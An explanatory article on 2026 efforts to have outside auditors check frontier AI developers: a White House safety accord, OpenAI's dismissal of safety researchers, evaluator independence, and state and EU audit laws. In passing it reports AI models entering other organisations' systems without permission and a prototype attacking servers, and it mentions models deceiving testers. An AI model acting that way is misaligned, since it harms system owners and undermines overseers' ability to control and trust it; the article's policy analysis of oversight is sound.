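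*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan involves outside auditors in more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were good but relied only on goodwill, which he did not think was enough. A company that reports incidents voluntarily may embarrass itself while a rival with worse incidents keeps quiet, and it also gives material to anyone who wants to sue. These risks could lead companies to report less once public attention moves elsewhere.

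### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

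Under the document's wording, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), monitoring should cover training as well as deployment, so it could reach an internal prototype that pre-release tests would miss. The outsider has the narrower task of assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a developer intends its monitor to cover only products that customers use, an auditor could confirm that the monitor works as intended while a prototype inside the company attacks someone else's servers. The Illinois audits have a similar weakness because they rely on developers' own frameworks.

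The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say who might sit on it.

The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai, whose firm Schellman sells this kind of work, points out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside review of the quality of their work. Her firm would probably gain from such rules, since it already has accreditations that a small research group may lack. But she is right about the gap, since METR, Scale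 AI (which Meta partly owns) and an accounting firm on a seven-figure contract could all call themselves independent evaluators of Meta.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

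OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In a public statement on 9 October, it called the problem a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

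Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni, who worked on ensuring that AI systems can be monitored, believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any improper communication with METR and denied leaking to the press any concerns about monitoring one of OpenAI's models.

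Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. An employee whose job legitimately includes talking to an evaluator could still share something outside the agreed terms. A company could also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Korbak's claim, even if true, would not prove which of these happened.

The dismissals could affect evaluators in either case. METR got its broader collection of transcripts because its staff asked questions and people inside OpenAI helped answer them. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may now send less, or wait for a lawyer to approve each answer. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors can see. Forlini does not report that OpenAI has done either. Clear written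 rules about what staff may share would protect the company's secrets and the employees who deal with auditors.

### Deadlines in December

The accord had no dates until early December, when the six companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, replaces xAI on the December list. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

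The deadlines are still voluntary, and auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, which is only formal adoption. No one will be able to judge working adoption by New Year.

The order of the deadlines is also a little awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use. This could help if the auditor tells the company that a draft standard is too weak. It could also create the conflict of interest that Desai warns about, if the auditor helps write the standard.

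Six large companies will be looking for auditors in the same few weeks. METR was already too busy to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, so some of the companies will probably turn to security consultancies or accounting firms. Those firms have more staff and more experience with formal audits, but fewer people who know how a model might deceive its testers.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Critics have also singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective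 ways of doing good and in which many people worry about AI disasters.

METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. The timing is a good answer for the August investigation but a weaker one for any later work METR does at OpenAI, since the investigator could step aside from that work.

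The criticisms also imply opposite errors. A friend or former colleague of OpenAI's staff might be too lenient, while someone who fears an AI disaster might be too severe. Publishing methods and evidence helps address the concern about effective altruism, because readers can then check whether the conclusions follow. It helps less with personal ties, which may affect which questions an evaluator agrees not to ask.

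METR also helped to invent the kind of policy it might be asked to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws partly on "responsible scaling policies", which METR first proposed and under which a developer adopts stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. This history gives METR expertise, but it may also make METR slow to notice faults in the idea, so a second opinion from an auditor with no attachment to it would be useful.

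The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations measure performance but neglect things like how often a model writes insecure code. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but no developer would willingly show them its secrets. Having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator, as in Gujarat, would address some of these problems more directly than searching for people with no connections at all.

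### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to answer some of the questions that the accord leaves open. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these, but it describes their contents straightforwardly. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause very large-scale harm.

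| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have a yearly independent audit | Signed in July; audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency convenes groups to write standards for verification organisations | Enacted; no duty on developers to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must join a state register before they offer or conduct AI audits | Enacted; no duty on developers to hire one |
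| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission studies how to license verification organisations | Enacted; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Operating, but companies choose whether to sign |
| White House accord | Six companies hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Voluntary, with no penalty |

No American state yet requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Connecticut's pilot will be optional when it begins. The Illinois duty is the strictest American measure. Its ban on financial ties addresses one of Desai's questions, though lawyers may still have to work out whether free use of a developer's models counts as a tie.

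California has instead started by regulating the auditors. Its ban on unregistered audits could eventually keep out firms that sell lenient audits, if the state sets a serious standard for registration. The ban could also burden small research groups. METR called its work at OpenAI an investigation, and a group like it would need to know whether such work counts as an "AI audit".

The European code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines was due to begin a year later. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other means. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified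 evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because so few evaluators are available.

### Why six companies signed

One explanation for the accord is that the companies already accepted outside evaluation and were ready to put it in writing. This fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fairly well, since all three had let outsiders test their models before anyone asked them to sign. The outside auditor may be a modest addition for them. The explanation is less convincing for xAI, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and failed the institute's index.

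The July incident and others like it explain the accord's timing much better. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident during testing. The signatories specifically promised to stop their models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", which is very likely a response to the summer's events. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also treats the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

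The incidents do not explain why the response was voluntary. Maxwell and colleagues' theory suggests that an industry regulates itself to head off a stricter law. The companies had some reason to worry about one. States had passed audit laws, an election was five weeks away, and 73% of respondents in a September poll cited by The Straits Times feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Some signatories were also on friendly terms with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, though a donation does not show why a company signed.

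But Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, as Curi notes, so there was little immediate federal law to forestall. At least two signatories also wanted more than the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including requirements for independent assessment. A company might do this sincerely, or because it prefers one national rule to a different one in each state, but in either case it wants some law.

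The White House had its own reasons to prefer a promise, and they probably differed from the companies' motives. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and the accord let him respond to public concern without any. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while the text leaves room for later legislation. The incidents therefore probably explain the accord's subject and timing, and the administration's dislike of regulation probably explains why it took the form of a promise.

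Their contracts with auditors will be better evidence of those motives than their signatures. A company that mainly wants to discourage legislation only needs to announce that it has an auditor, but one that wants to prevent another attack like the one in July needs the auditor to be able to examine internal prototypes, speak freely with staff and publish an unfavourable finding.
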